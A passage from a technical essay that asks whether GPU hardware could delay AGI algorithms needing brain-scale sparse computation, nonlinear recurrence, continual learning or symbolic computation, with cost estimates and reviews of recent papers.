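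This is a fairly optimistic reading of the evidence. Byrnes started from a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

One commenter replied that Byrnes had counted sparse operations, while the card's advertised speed is for dense ones. The brain's wiring is at least ten times sparser than a full table, so a dense copy would have 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. Updating all of them 100 times a second takes 10^17 operations a second. The arithmetic is right. Missing connections account for a factor of ten in the thousandfold gap between the sparse and dense counts, and neurons that are silent at a given moment account for the remaining factor of 100.

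AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a different method and gets a range that includes the commenter's number. It estimates that signals cross 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 links in the brain each second, and converts this using the speed at which computers follow links through large networks of data. The result is 0.9 × 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 operations a second. The computers used for the conversion could do over 500 arithmetic operations in the time they took to follow one link.

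The commenter also argued that memory bandwidth would be the real limit. A program that skips the zeros still has to read about one byte per signal, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes a second, so the job would need 100 cards. This estimate is right for bandwidth but leaves out storage. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synapses take up 10^14 bytes, and each card has 24 billion bytes of memory, so storing them takes about 4,200 cards.

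Jacob Cannell, who runs a company that rents out GPUs, made a related criticism of a draft of Byrnes's post, arguing that memory would be a bigger problem than arithmetic. He has since applied the point to large numbers of AGIs, estimating that a million copies of a model with 100 trillion weights would take about 10 million GPUs if each copy needed private memory worth just 1% of the model's size.

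A second commenter, an anonymous engineer who works on accelerators, did count storage. The engineer assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all updated 1,000 times a second, which is 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. That would take only 17 H100s at Nvidia's best advertised speed. But the weights take up 68 trillion bytes, so the engineer arrived at 960 data-centre GPUs with 80 billion bytes of memory each. These would cost $24 million at $25,000 apiece, and perhaps $50 million with supporting infrastructure.

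The engineer's storage estimate is right, since 850 such GPUs would be just enough, but two other parts of the estimate are wrong. Reading every weight 1,000 times a second takes 6.8 × 10^16 bytes a second, and 960 H100s can read only 3.2 × 10^15, so the machine would run 21 times slower than a brain unless the program skipped silent neurons. The engineer also left out the positions of the connections. At two bytes each, they would triple the storage and raise the cost to about $150 million. The engineer thought current AI companies could easily afford $50 million, and they could easily afford $150 million too.

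Byrnes did not dispute most of this arithmetic, but he objected that software need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. In the brain, he suggested, a thought might be a random set of active neurons drawn from a giant pool, and a program could represent it much more efficiently with a serial number. He also suggested that a programmer might replace a cluster of 100 neurons with one unit that does whatever the cluster does. He compared a faithful copy of the brain to a program that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor.

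He later added an example from video games. A programmer who wanted a perfect software copy of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz console from 1990, struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Imperfect copies that played the same games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

The evidence is mixed on whether a brain can be compressed like this. Byrnes estimated that an adult stores at most 10 billion bytes of useful knowledge, about one bit for every thousand synapses. He raised the limit to 100 billion after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised 9,000 books. Byrnes stood by his conclusion, but 100 billion bytes would not fit on the one card he started with. The first commenter accepted that the brain's knowledge might be compact but argued that this doesn't help, because compact forms take more computation to use. A program can look up a fact in a large,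 sparse table by reading a few entries, but if the same facts are stored in a small dense network, it has to use every weight each time.

To test this, Byrnes compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the brain's language areas. He estimated that two passes through GPT-3 take 3 × 10^11 operations and that a third of a second of activity in the language areas takes 3 × 10^12, so the dense model needed a tenth as many. The commenter put the figures at 8 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^11. The commenter's figure for GPT-3 is more accurate, since the model has 175 billion weights and two passes take at least 7 × 10^11 operations. Either brain figure could be right, because the number depends on how often neurons fire. On these estimates, GPT-3 and the language areas use roughly similar numbers of operations, so neither side of the argument gets the large advantage it needs. GPT-3 can also do only some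 of what the language areas do.

Another researcher, known as Davidad, thought that Byrnes's estimate was too low by a factor of 1,000, mainly because of the chemistry by which synapses learn. He imagined about ten changing quantities in each small section of a neuron, updated around 100 times a second. If every synapse worked this way and each quantity took one byte, memory traffic alone would be 10^17 bytes a second, which is the full memory bandwidth of 30,000 H100s.

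Leaving that possibility aside, suppose Byrnes is wrong about compression and the missing ingredient needs 10^14 separate connections. At three bytes each, for a weight and its position, they fit on 3,750 H100s. Those chips could read every connection about 42 times a second, while the brain uses each one at most about once a second. In principle, the network could run at 42 times human speed and get through 20 years of experience in about six months. The slowdown would be nearly 900-fold by the measure used here, with almost all of the arithmetic units idle, but a large lab could still pay for the run.

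Communication between chips could be a bottleneck. If every signal needs a 4-byte message, each chip would have to handle about 107 billion bytes a second to run at human speed. The direct links between neighbouring H100s can carry that much, but the usual network connection between more distant ones can carry only about half of it. The programmer would have to keep closely connected neurons on the same or neighbouring chips. Most connections in the brain are short, which would help.

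Smaller experiments are much cheaper. A network with a thousandth of the brain's connections would fit on four H100s, and one with a honey bee's billion synapses would need 3 GB, an eighth of a gaming card's memory. A university group could run either one if somebody wrote the kernels. But the idea might show its value only at a much larger scale, as neural networks did, and few people might be willing to pay for 3,750 GPUs based on results from a network the size of a bee's brain.

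## If the idea needs recurrent computation

A computation is recurrent when each step needs the result of the step before. Brains work this way, since what a neuron does now depends on what its neighbours did a moment ago. The best neural networks for language also worked this way until 2017, when a design that suited GPUs better replaced them. Researchers have since spent years trying to bring recurrence back, so we can measure an adoption lag in this case.

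### Why step-by-step networks train slowly

A recurrent neural network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. It computes each new state from the previous state and the current token. The best-known version is the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. Because each state depends on the one before it, a text of *T* tokens takes *T* steps in order, however many arithmetic units the chip has.

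A transformer in training can process all the tokens at once, because the comparisons attention makes within a layer don't depend on each other's results. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), gave this as their reason for dropping recurrence. They wrote that its sequential nature "precludes parallelization within training examples", which matters most for long texts, because memory limits how many texts a chip can process at once. They also chose between two common forms of attention partly because of hardware. Both need similar amounts of computation in theory, but the one they chose can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

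Training a recurrent network efficiently on an H100 can require more memory than the chip has. In a network with many layers, each with a state of 4,096 numbers, one layer's table of weights fills 34 million bytes at 16 bits. The chip needs 10 microseconds to read it, so processing one text at a time is about 300 times slower, the usual slowdown for weights used only once. Running 300 texts side by side would fix this, but training has to keep every state until the weight updates have been calculated. With 300 texts of 1,000 tokens, the states take up 2.5 billion bytes per layer, which is manageable for a modest number of layers. With 300 texts of 64,000 tokens, they take up 157 billion bytes per layer, about twice the H100's entire memory. A transformer avoids the problem because one long text supplies thousands of tokens at once.

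### Regrouping the steps

Researchers recovered most of the speed by changing the update. In an LSTM, the new state depends on the old one through curves that squash large numbers. Without the curves, the update can be linear:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

Here *h* is the state, and *a* and *b* can depend on the current token but not on the state. Step 1 followed by step 2 is itself a linear step, which multiplies the state by *a*₂*a*₁ and adds *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂. A chip can compute both quantities before the state is available.

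Suppose four tokens give the updates 2*h* + 1, 3*h*, *h* + 4 and 2*h* + 5, and the state starts at 0. Applying them in order gives the states 1, 3, 7 and 19. A chip can instead merge the first two updates into 6*h* + 3 and, at the same time, the last two into 2*h* + 13. Merging those results gives 12*h* + 19, which is 19 when *h* is 0, so the chip reaches the final state in two rounds instead of four steps. The partial results also give the states in between. The first merge gives 3 after two tokens, and applying the third update to that gives 3 + 4 = 7.

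This procedure, called a parallel scan, dates from the 1980s. Each round halves the number of pieces, so *T* steps take about log₂*T* rounds, which is 16 for 64,000 tokens and 20 for a million. It works only if two merged updates are no more complicated than one. Two squashed steps can't be merged this simply, so the procedure fails for an LSTM.

Even linear updates can take too much computation to merge. For a state of *d* numbers, *a* is a table with *d* rows and *d* columns. Applying it once takes about *d*² operations, but merging two such tables takes about *d*³. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, calls this unfeasible in practice. Designers therefore restrict the table, most simply by making it diagonal, so that each number in the state has its own multiplier and is updated without using the others.

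### From S4 to the hybrid models

Networks with linear gates go back to at least 2017. S4 (2022) and Mamba (2023) are the best-known modern versions, and both use diagonal tables or something close to them. DeltaNet (2021) and RWKV-7 (2025), the latest in a line of recurrent language models, allow slightly richer tables. xLSTM (2024) is an attempt to modernise the LSTM.

These models need little memory to run. A transformer has to store data for every token it has read, while a recurrent network stores only its state. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a layer of Gated DeltaNet, an improved DeltaNet, stores about 1 million bytes and an ordinary attention layer stores more than 100 million. But the small state can't hold every detail of a long text, and recurrent models are poor at copying or looking up something they read much earlier.

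Labs dealt with this by mixing the two kinds of layer, as in Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear in 2025, and Qwen 3.5 in 2026. Merrill and colleagues ran the same tests on several of the released models. The long-text column gives scores at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Maths | Long texts |
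|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM (2025) | all | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 18.3 | – |
| Falcon Mamba (2024) | all | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron-H (2025) | 92% | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 54.6 | – |
| Falcon H1 (2025) | all, each with attention alongside | 7 billion | 12 trillion | 65.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 75% | 3 billion | 6 trillion | 68.5 | 90.2 |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | 75% | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 55.1 | 86.4 |
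| Olmo 3 (2025) | none | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 54.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | none | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 67.2 | 90.1 |

Most of these comparisons are rough because the models were trained on different data. The exception is the comparison of Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues replaced three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and changed little else. Olmo Hybrid processed training text slightly faster in early benchmarks, so the rewritten recurrence has a slowdown factor of about one. The hybrid also needed 49% fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

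The hybrid did less well after the final stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It scored 10.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 20.4 for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues had reused the transformer's training recipe and expect one better suited to the hybrid to help. Software was also a problem. Rounding errors seem to build up in a recurrent state, and with the settings that kept its answers accurate, the hybrid generated text at only 0.5 to 0.9 times the transformer's speed.

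The adoption lag depends on where you start counting. The hybrids of 2025 came eight years after the linear gates of 2017, four years after DeltaNet, three after S4 and two after Mamba. None of these is the lag to adoption at the largest scale, though.

The largest hybrids that Merrill and colleagues list use about 9 billion weights per token, a quarter of what DeepSeek's V3 used in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their biggest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use recurrence. Three or four years is therefore a reasonable estimate for adoption at medium scale, and a minimum for the largest models.

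Hardware explains only part of that. Linear recurrence already ran well on GPUs in 2022. Researchers spent much of the remaining time learning that purely recurrent models recall badly, that adding some attention fixes this, and that the mixture is worth the trouble. Merrill and colleagues think the field still has no consensus on the last point, partly because nobody had run a controlled comparison at large scale. So an idea that ran well on GPUs still took years to adopt, which counts against Alexander's assumption of a lag near zero. But halving the training tokens is a modest gain for rebuilding a lab's software, and labs would probably have worked faster for a larger one.

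### What parallel designs cannot compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers straight after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Such a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the input is. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that count how many of their inputs are on, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

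Tracking the ball in a shell game is probably outside this class. Someone puts a ball under one of five cups, reads out a long list of swaps and asks where the ball is. The known parallel solutions need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. Most complexity theorists believe a fixed depth isn't enough, but nobody has proved it. Tracking variables in a computer program or chess pieces through a list of moves can involve the same problem.

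Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, labs that choose designs for fast training on GPUs are also choosing models that cannot follow long chains of dependent steps in one pass. The proof concerns only exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real transformer may handle 20 swaps well.

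Two years later, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit, despite their recurrent form. In the paper's experiments, neither model learned a version of the shell game with a fixed number of layers, while a traditional recurrent network learned it with one. The restricted table caused the failure. Swapping two cups is a linear operation, but a diagonal table cannot express it, because it updates each number in the state without using the others. With richer tables that depend on the input, a linear model learned the task with one layer and still ran in parallel. RWKV-7 and a slightly modified DeltaNet can also do it. Failure at the shell game is therefore a weakness of particular designs and does not prove that speed on GPUs rules out tracking a state.

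Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, showed that linear recurrent networks need barely more depth than transformers, while nonlinear ones probably need depth that grows with the square of the logarithm of the text's length. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. Even a chip with unlimited arithmetic units would therefore take 16 to 20 times as long to run a nonlinear network as a linear one.

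The extra depth can be useful. The same team trained small networks on examples with up to 100 points to determine whether a chain of links leads from one point to another, then tested them on examples with up to 300. The nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet all got much worse as the examples grew. The result is clear, but the problem is a toy one, and nobody knows how often ordinary reasoning depends on the same ability.

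### Writing the steps down

A transformer can work through a problem over several passes, reading its own earlier output each time. Chatbots work this way, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't cover it. A model can write down where the ball is after the first swap, use that to work out where it is after the second, and continue for as many steps as it needs. With this kind of written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. Reasoning models rely on this, writing long chains of thought before they answer.

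Writing out steps takes time because every token needs a full pass through the model. At 21 milliseconds a pass, the minimum for a 70-billion-weight model on an H100, tracking a shell game with 10,000 swaps would take three and a half minutes at one token per swap. A suitable recurrent layer could follow the swaps as it read them. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves mathematically that adding recurrent layers can reduce how much a model has to write. Labs can tolerate delays of this size, so GPUs do not prevent sequential reasoning, though they may make some of it slow.

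### Training nonlinear networks in parallel

The LSTM has also made a partial return. In ParaRNN, the program first guesses every state in the text at once. Close to each guess, the squashing curve is nearly a straight line, so the program replaces the nonlinear update with a linear one. A parallel scan solves the linear version to get better guesses, and the program repeats the process until the guesses stop changing. This is Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations.

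In the worst case the number of repeats equals the length of the text, which saves no time. For the networks Danieli and colleagues tried, three repeats were always enough. With three repeats, a text of 64,000 tokens takes about 48 rounds instead of 64,000 steps. Their software ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version. They trained adapted LSTMs and similar networks with 7 billion weights, which predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba models of that size.

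Two restrictions remain. Danieli and colleagues had to redesign the networks so that the tables in the linear version took little computation to merge, the same compromise Mamba makes. A new design might also need far more than three repeats. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026), a thesis on these methods, draws on earlier work that links success to predictability. The method is fast for systems whose future is easy to predict, but may be slow for chaotic ones. *Riccati State Space Models* (2026) proposes a way to run nonlinear models in parallel with no repeats.

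The mathematics was already old when Danieli and others first combined Newton's method with parallel scans for neural networks in 2023. The 7-billion-weight models came in 2025, eight years after the transformer paper, and needed new kernels but no new kind of chip. The idea could have been tested fairly years earlier if more people had thought it worth the programming effort, although the test ended in a tie.

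Small recurrent models show more clearly what repeated steps can do. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network that repeatedly applies one local rule to a row of digits until nothing changes. It learned addition from 16-digit numbers and, Wei reports, added million-digit numbers without a mistake. The number of steps depends on how far carries travel. They rarely travel far in a random sum, but adding 1 to a million nines takes a number of steps proportional to the length. The result comes from a single-author preprint and concerns addition, which calculators already do. It supports the view that repeating a learned rule helps a network handle longer problems than it trained on, but not that such a network can reason about anything else.

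### Does a tie mean that nothing is hidden?

In a 2025 debate about Byrnes's view that AGI needs a different and much more efficient algorithm, one participant said that RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and others had caught up with the transformer but not gone far beyond it. The participant concluded that these models share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If that is right, reliance on GPUs is probably not keeping researchers from much better ideas, because they have tried the alternatives and found that they perform about equally well. Another participant replied that the shared bottleneck might come from the whole approach.

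The bottleneck could also come from the chips. Before anyone trains a design with 7 billion weights, it has to run fast enough on GPUs, and nearly all of these designs met that requirement by making their updates linear. The clearest case is xLSTM, which began with two kinds of recurrent cell, one linear and one that runs step by step, but uses only the linear one in its 7-billion-weight version. The 2024 proof shows that the form that lets S4 and Mamba run in parallel also gives them the same limit as the transformer. A tie between designs that were all fast enough on GPUs is weak evidence about how the slower designs would have performed.

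ParaRNN is better evidence for the original inference because its networks are nonlinear and still only matched the transformer. But the comparison used average accuracy at predicting text, which might hardly change even if a model got much better at long chains of steps.

The tie is not exact either. For *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues trained models of about a billion weights on identical data and measured their errors in bits per byte, where lower is better. Mamba2 scored 0.718, the transformer 0.682, pure Gated DeltaNet 0.677 and the hybrid 0.669. That order fits the theory that tracking a state helps, but a hybrid without the modification that lets DeltaNet express swaps scored slightly better, at 0.667, so state tracking may not be the reason.

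The inference is fairly convincing for new ways to pass information along a text inside a network that learns to predict the next token. Years of work on such ideas have cut the number of training tokens needed by perhaps half. The inference is weak for ideas that change how a network learns, because every model in the comparison learned in the same way.

The recurrent idea that GPUs would hinder most is a nonlinear network with a large, densely connected state and chaotic behaviour. Neither parallel scans nor Newton's method would speed it up much, so its steps would have to run in order. Whether that matters depends on how much experience the network needs. At 10 microseconds a step, a single stream of 6 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Olmo 3, would take almost two years. Twenty years of experience at 100 steps a second is only 63 billion steps, which would take about a week.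 That adds little to the six months that the brain-sized sparse network would need on 3,750 H100s.

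## If the idea needs learning that continues during use

A recurrent network's state lasts only as long as the text it is reading. An LLM's weights last longer, but they stop changing when training ends. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that providers update deployed models every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Between updates, whatever a user teaches the model stays in the text of that conversation.

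Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the main gap is the lack of learning during use. He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his show and found that they never got better at the job the way his human editors had. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he expected labs to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years.

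Others expect it sooner or think it matters less. Replying to Patel's first essay, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028, arguing that AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what training by reward already does. He thinks current AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but are improving at both. He also thinks other weaknesses hold AIs back more in most useful work.

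None of these arguments depends on GPUs. Patel sees no obvious way to fit continual learning into an LLM. The hardware worry is separate and concerns cost.

### What a private copy of the weights costs

LLM services are cheap because many users share one copy of the weights. Suppose the weights take up 50 GB and the chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, as an H100 does. Generating a token requires reading all the weights, so one user gets at most 67 tokens a second. If a hundred users share the weights, the chip can compute a token for each of them every time it reads the weights. That gives about 6,700 tokens a second in total, provided that arithmetic and other uses of memory don't set a lower limit. At one byte per weight, the arithmetic takes about a third of the H100's peak speed.

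If the model has learned something different from each user by changing all its weights, the chip has to read 5,000 GB to produce a hundred tokens. The hundred users are then back to sharing 67 tokens a second.

Most of this loss disappears if only a small part of the weights is personal. If a fraction *f* of the weights differs between users and there are *B* users, each round of tokens requires reading

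50 GB × (1 − *f* + *Bf*)

For a hundred users, this gives:

| Personal share of weights | Data read per round | Tokens per second, all users | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 GB | 6,700 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 55 GB | 6,100 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 GB | 3,370 | 50% |
| 10% | 545 GB | 610 | 9% |
| All | 5,000 GB | 67 | 1% |

The second column is also the amount of memory the weights occupy. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the last three rows need more than one chip, and the speeds shown for them are per chip. A hundred full copies, one for each user, fit on 63 H100s, which could give each user 42 tokens a second. That is a good service for the users, but the company would be paying for 63 chips to hold the weights when one was enough before. At $25,000 a chip, that is about $16,000 of hardware per user.

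This loss arises only when the weights differ between users, and it affects writing much more than reading or training, where one long document is a large batch by itself. Patel likes a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that many copies of a model could be used separately, and what they learn could then be added to one central model. That model would change all the time but still be the same for everyone, so batching would work as it does now. But a law firm, for example, probably doesn't want what its copy learned in weights that its rivals also use.

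### Small private changes

The usual way to personalise a model with little extra memory is to use an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a table of weights unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank (the width of the thin tables) of 16, the correction has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million. With adapters of this size on every table, the chip in the example would serve a hundred users at 56% of full speed, compared with 1% for full private copies.

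*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model retains the facts it learns. The researchers taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a fresh adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. Then they asked questions about the first nineteen facts. Some questions required using a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

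When the training text repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model, given the fact in its prompt, answered 91% correctly under more lenient marking.

In the follow-up experiments, the way the team taught later facts changed how well earlier facts survived by 38 percentage points, while the way it taught the earlier facts made no clear difference. Changing all the weights instead of training an adapter did not remove the problem, so the small size of the adapters is not the cause. Pushing successive adapters to change the weights in separate directions also made little difference (47% against 44% on the harder questions). The model had not lost the facts completely. When it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, it typically still kept 69% of the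 increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating that fact. This looks like a problem with how the training rule stores and retrieves information, which a different chip would not fix.

But this conflicts with batching. Merging an adapter into the weights makes the whole table specific to one user. Keeping the adapters separate preserves the shared copy, but twenty adapters on every table would add 16% to the weights and cut the speed to about 6% of the original. If a user taught the model something every day, the system would soon need a way to compress what it had learned.

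Other 2026 work is more encouraging, though on narrower tests. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that keeps training a model on its own stored experiences while users chat with it. On one adversarial task, updating the weights led to less forgetting than keeping the experiences in the prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several families of methods on sequences of tasks and finds none that is best overall. Methods that train a model to imitate another model's outputs gathered knowledge steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts. Training by reward during use coped best with changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

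### Memory that changes as the model reads

A second family of methods changes some weights with every stretch of text. In test-time training, which Yu Sun and others developed, part of the model is a small network that keeps learning from the text in front of it. Google's Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, introduced, extends this idea. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, roughly a label and the content to file under it. The memory network tries to predict the value from the key, and the model changes the network's weights *M* according to the error:

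*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇*ℓ*(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the token, *ℓ* is the squared error and ∇*ℓ* is its gradient, which determines the size and direction of the change needed to reduce the error. Behrouz and his co-authors call this gradient the surprise. *S* carries over some of the surprise from recent tokens, *α* sets how much the memory forgets, and the model computes *α*, *η* and *θ* from each token.

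Taken literally, this is a nonlinear recurrence and would run badly on a GPU, because each gradient depends on weights that the previous token has just changed. Titans avoids this by splitting the text into chunks and using the weights from the start of a chunk for every token in it, so the chip can compute all the chunk's gradients together as matrix multiplications. The remaining recurrence is linear in *S* and *M*, so a parallel scan can handle it. By the roofline formula, a chunk of about 300 tokens should be enough to keep an H100 busy. The memory can't use what it learns from a chunk until the chunk ends, but ordinary attention covers the delay.

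Titans' memory trained only slightly more slowly than Mamba2, and Behrouz and his co-authors attributed part of the difference to Mamba2's highly optimised kernel. With 760 million weights, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. They were also far better than earlier recurrent designs at finding a planted item in a long text.

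Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) independently rebuilt the design at small scale in *Titans Revisited*, with less favourable results. The memory consistently helped, but the whole model did not always beat ordinary baselines. They then froze everything except the memory, which continued learning from news articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the articles, then slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen part kept producing keys and values in the old way while the memory changed. The experiment was small, but it directly tested learning during use.

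Google's next design addresses a similar limitation. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) write in *Nested Learning* that what a model learns through test-time training does not persist once its context is gone. They propose a chain of feed-forward blocks that learn at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly and the slow ones retain older knowledge, so something a fast block overwrites may survive in a slow one and be recovered from there.

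The team converted Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design, which they call Hope. In one test, models studied two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, then translated from both. An ordinary LLM with the lessons in its context lost most of what it had gained. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores the ordinary LLM got when it learned each language separately. This is the best result of the group on forgetting, but the test covered only two lessons in a row, far less than six months of learning in a job. Hope also has weaknesses in ordinary use. A version without attention, trained from scratch, scored 14.8 on finding one of several planted items in 16,000 tokens, compared with 61.4 for a transformer.

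Behrouz and colleagues argue that the design needs little computation because only a few weights change at any moment, and because tokens between two updates can run in parallel. They found that updating the slowest block about every 2,000 tokens worked nearly as well as every 512 and ran much faster, which suits GPUs. Serving many users can still be slow, because a weight that has changed for one user stays specific to that user however rarely it changes again. If changes to the feed-forward blocks made half of the model's weights permanently user-specific, the hundred users in the earlier example would get about 130 tokens a second in total instead of 6,700.

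### Hinton's fast weights and mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that these networks need weights that change on more than one timescale. In a talk reported by Workday, a business software company, he said of transformers, "What they're missing at present is fast weights." He said the brain stores recent history efficiently by quickly changing its connections. Workday adds that digital hardware forces transformers to freeze their weights while they read a text.

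Titans changes weights in the middle of a text on ordinary accelerators, so the gloss goes too far. In a sense, the recurrent layers in the hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 do this too. Their state is a table that each token updates and that multiplies the next token, so it is effectively a set of fast weights. The table is small, so keeping one for every user takes little memory. Fast weights that last only for one text suit GPUs reasonably well. Changing weights are harder to support on GPUs when they last longer, differ between users and make up much of the model.

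Digital hardware favours copying. One set of fixed weights can run on a million chips, so every user benefits from the same training run. Hinton's "mortal computation" gives up this ability to copy. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes it as computation in which software and hardware are no longer clearly separate, so the knowledge in the weights is lost when the hardware fails. The paper suggests that learning rules of this type might suit analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as voltages, and chips modelled on the brain.

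If AGI needed that, today's data centres would be little help and the delay would be long. But this argument is about which machines could learn efficiently, so it gives no reason to think that a digital copy of the same learning rule would fail, only that it might cost more to run. Mortal machines would also lose AIs' ability to pool what all their copies had learned, which Patel thinks is the most important advantage.

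### Chips, price or a missing algorithm

The chips are barely an obstacle to research. A private copy of a model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 GB at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 could generate about 400 tokens a second from it. O'Neill and colleagues ran their experiments on single H100s and on machines with eight newer GPUs. This hardware ran their models well, but the models forgot most of what they had learned. The same hardware would have been enough to show that a method let a model retain twenty lessons. So a lack of suitable chips is unlikely to make a good idea of this kind look like a failure, unless the idea works only in much larger models.

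Expensive private weights could delay cheap products by years without delaying the first AGI much. A private copy of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with one byte for each of its 671 billion weights, would need nine H100 GPUs. At $25,000 per GPU, spread over three years, that is $75,000 a year before electricity. Few people would pay that for a chatbot that remembers their writing preferences, but a company might well pay it for an AI that learned a skilled job as a person does, since the price is comparable to a salary. Adapters or pooled learning could also lower the price considerably.

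Some obstacles to learning during use have nothing to do with chips. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle for released models is the loss of their certification, not GPU time. A company tests a specific file of weights for performance and safety, and the results no longer apply once the weights change. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, though one of the eight steps in its argument is unresolved.

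The learning itself also takes compute. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt put a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. If an algorithm learned as much from each experience as a person does, with a similar amount of computation, a lifetime's learning would take less than a tenth of the compute of such a run, even with a 300-fold slowdown. Greenblatt adds that learning that much from each experience might take more computation than the brain uses.

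GPUs would most hinder a learning rule that has to change every weight after every token and also needs a great deal of data. Reading and rewriting 50 GB of weights takes 30 milliseconds, so one copy could learn from 33 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. At that speed, the 6 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 would take more than 5,000 years, unless many copies could read different texts and merge what they learned. A lab that compared such a rule with ordinary training on an equal budget would find that it performed much worse, and would probably drop it, even if it learned far more from each token.

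## If the idea needs symbolic computation

Symbolic computation applies rules to discrete things, such as chess pieces, the lines of a proof or the instructions in a program. It dominated AI research until the 1980s, and some researchers, including Gary Marcus, think AGI will need neuro-symbolic systems, which combine it with neural networks. Symbolic computation runs very badly on GPUs but well on ordinary processors, which every AI data centre already has.

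### Why logic leaves a GPU idle

A satisfiability solver, a typical symbolic program, searches for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list. Suppose the clauses are "A or B", "not B or C" and "not B or not C". The solver first tries making A false. The first clause then forces B to be true, the second forces C to be true, and the third forces C to be false. That is a contradiction, so the solver goes back and makes A true.

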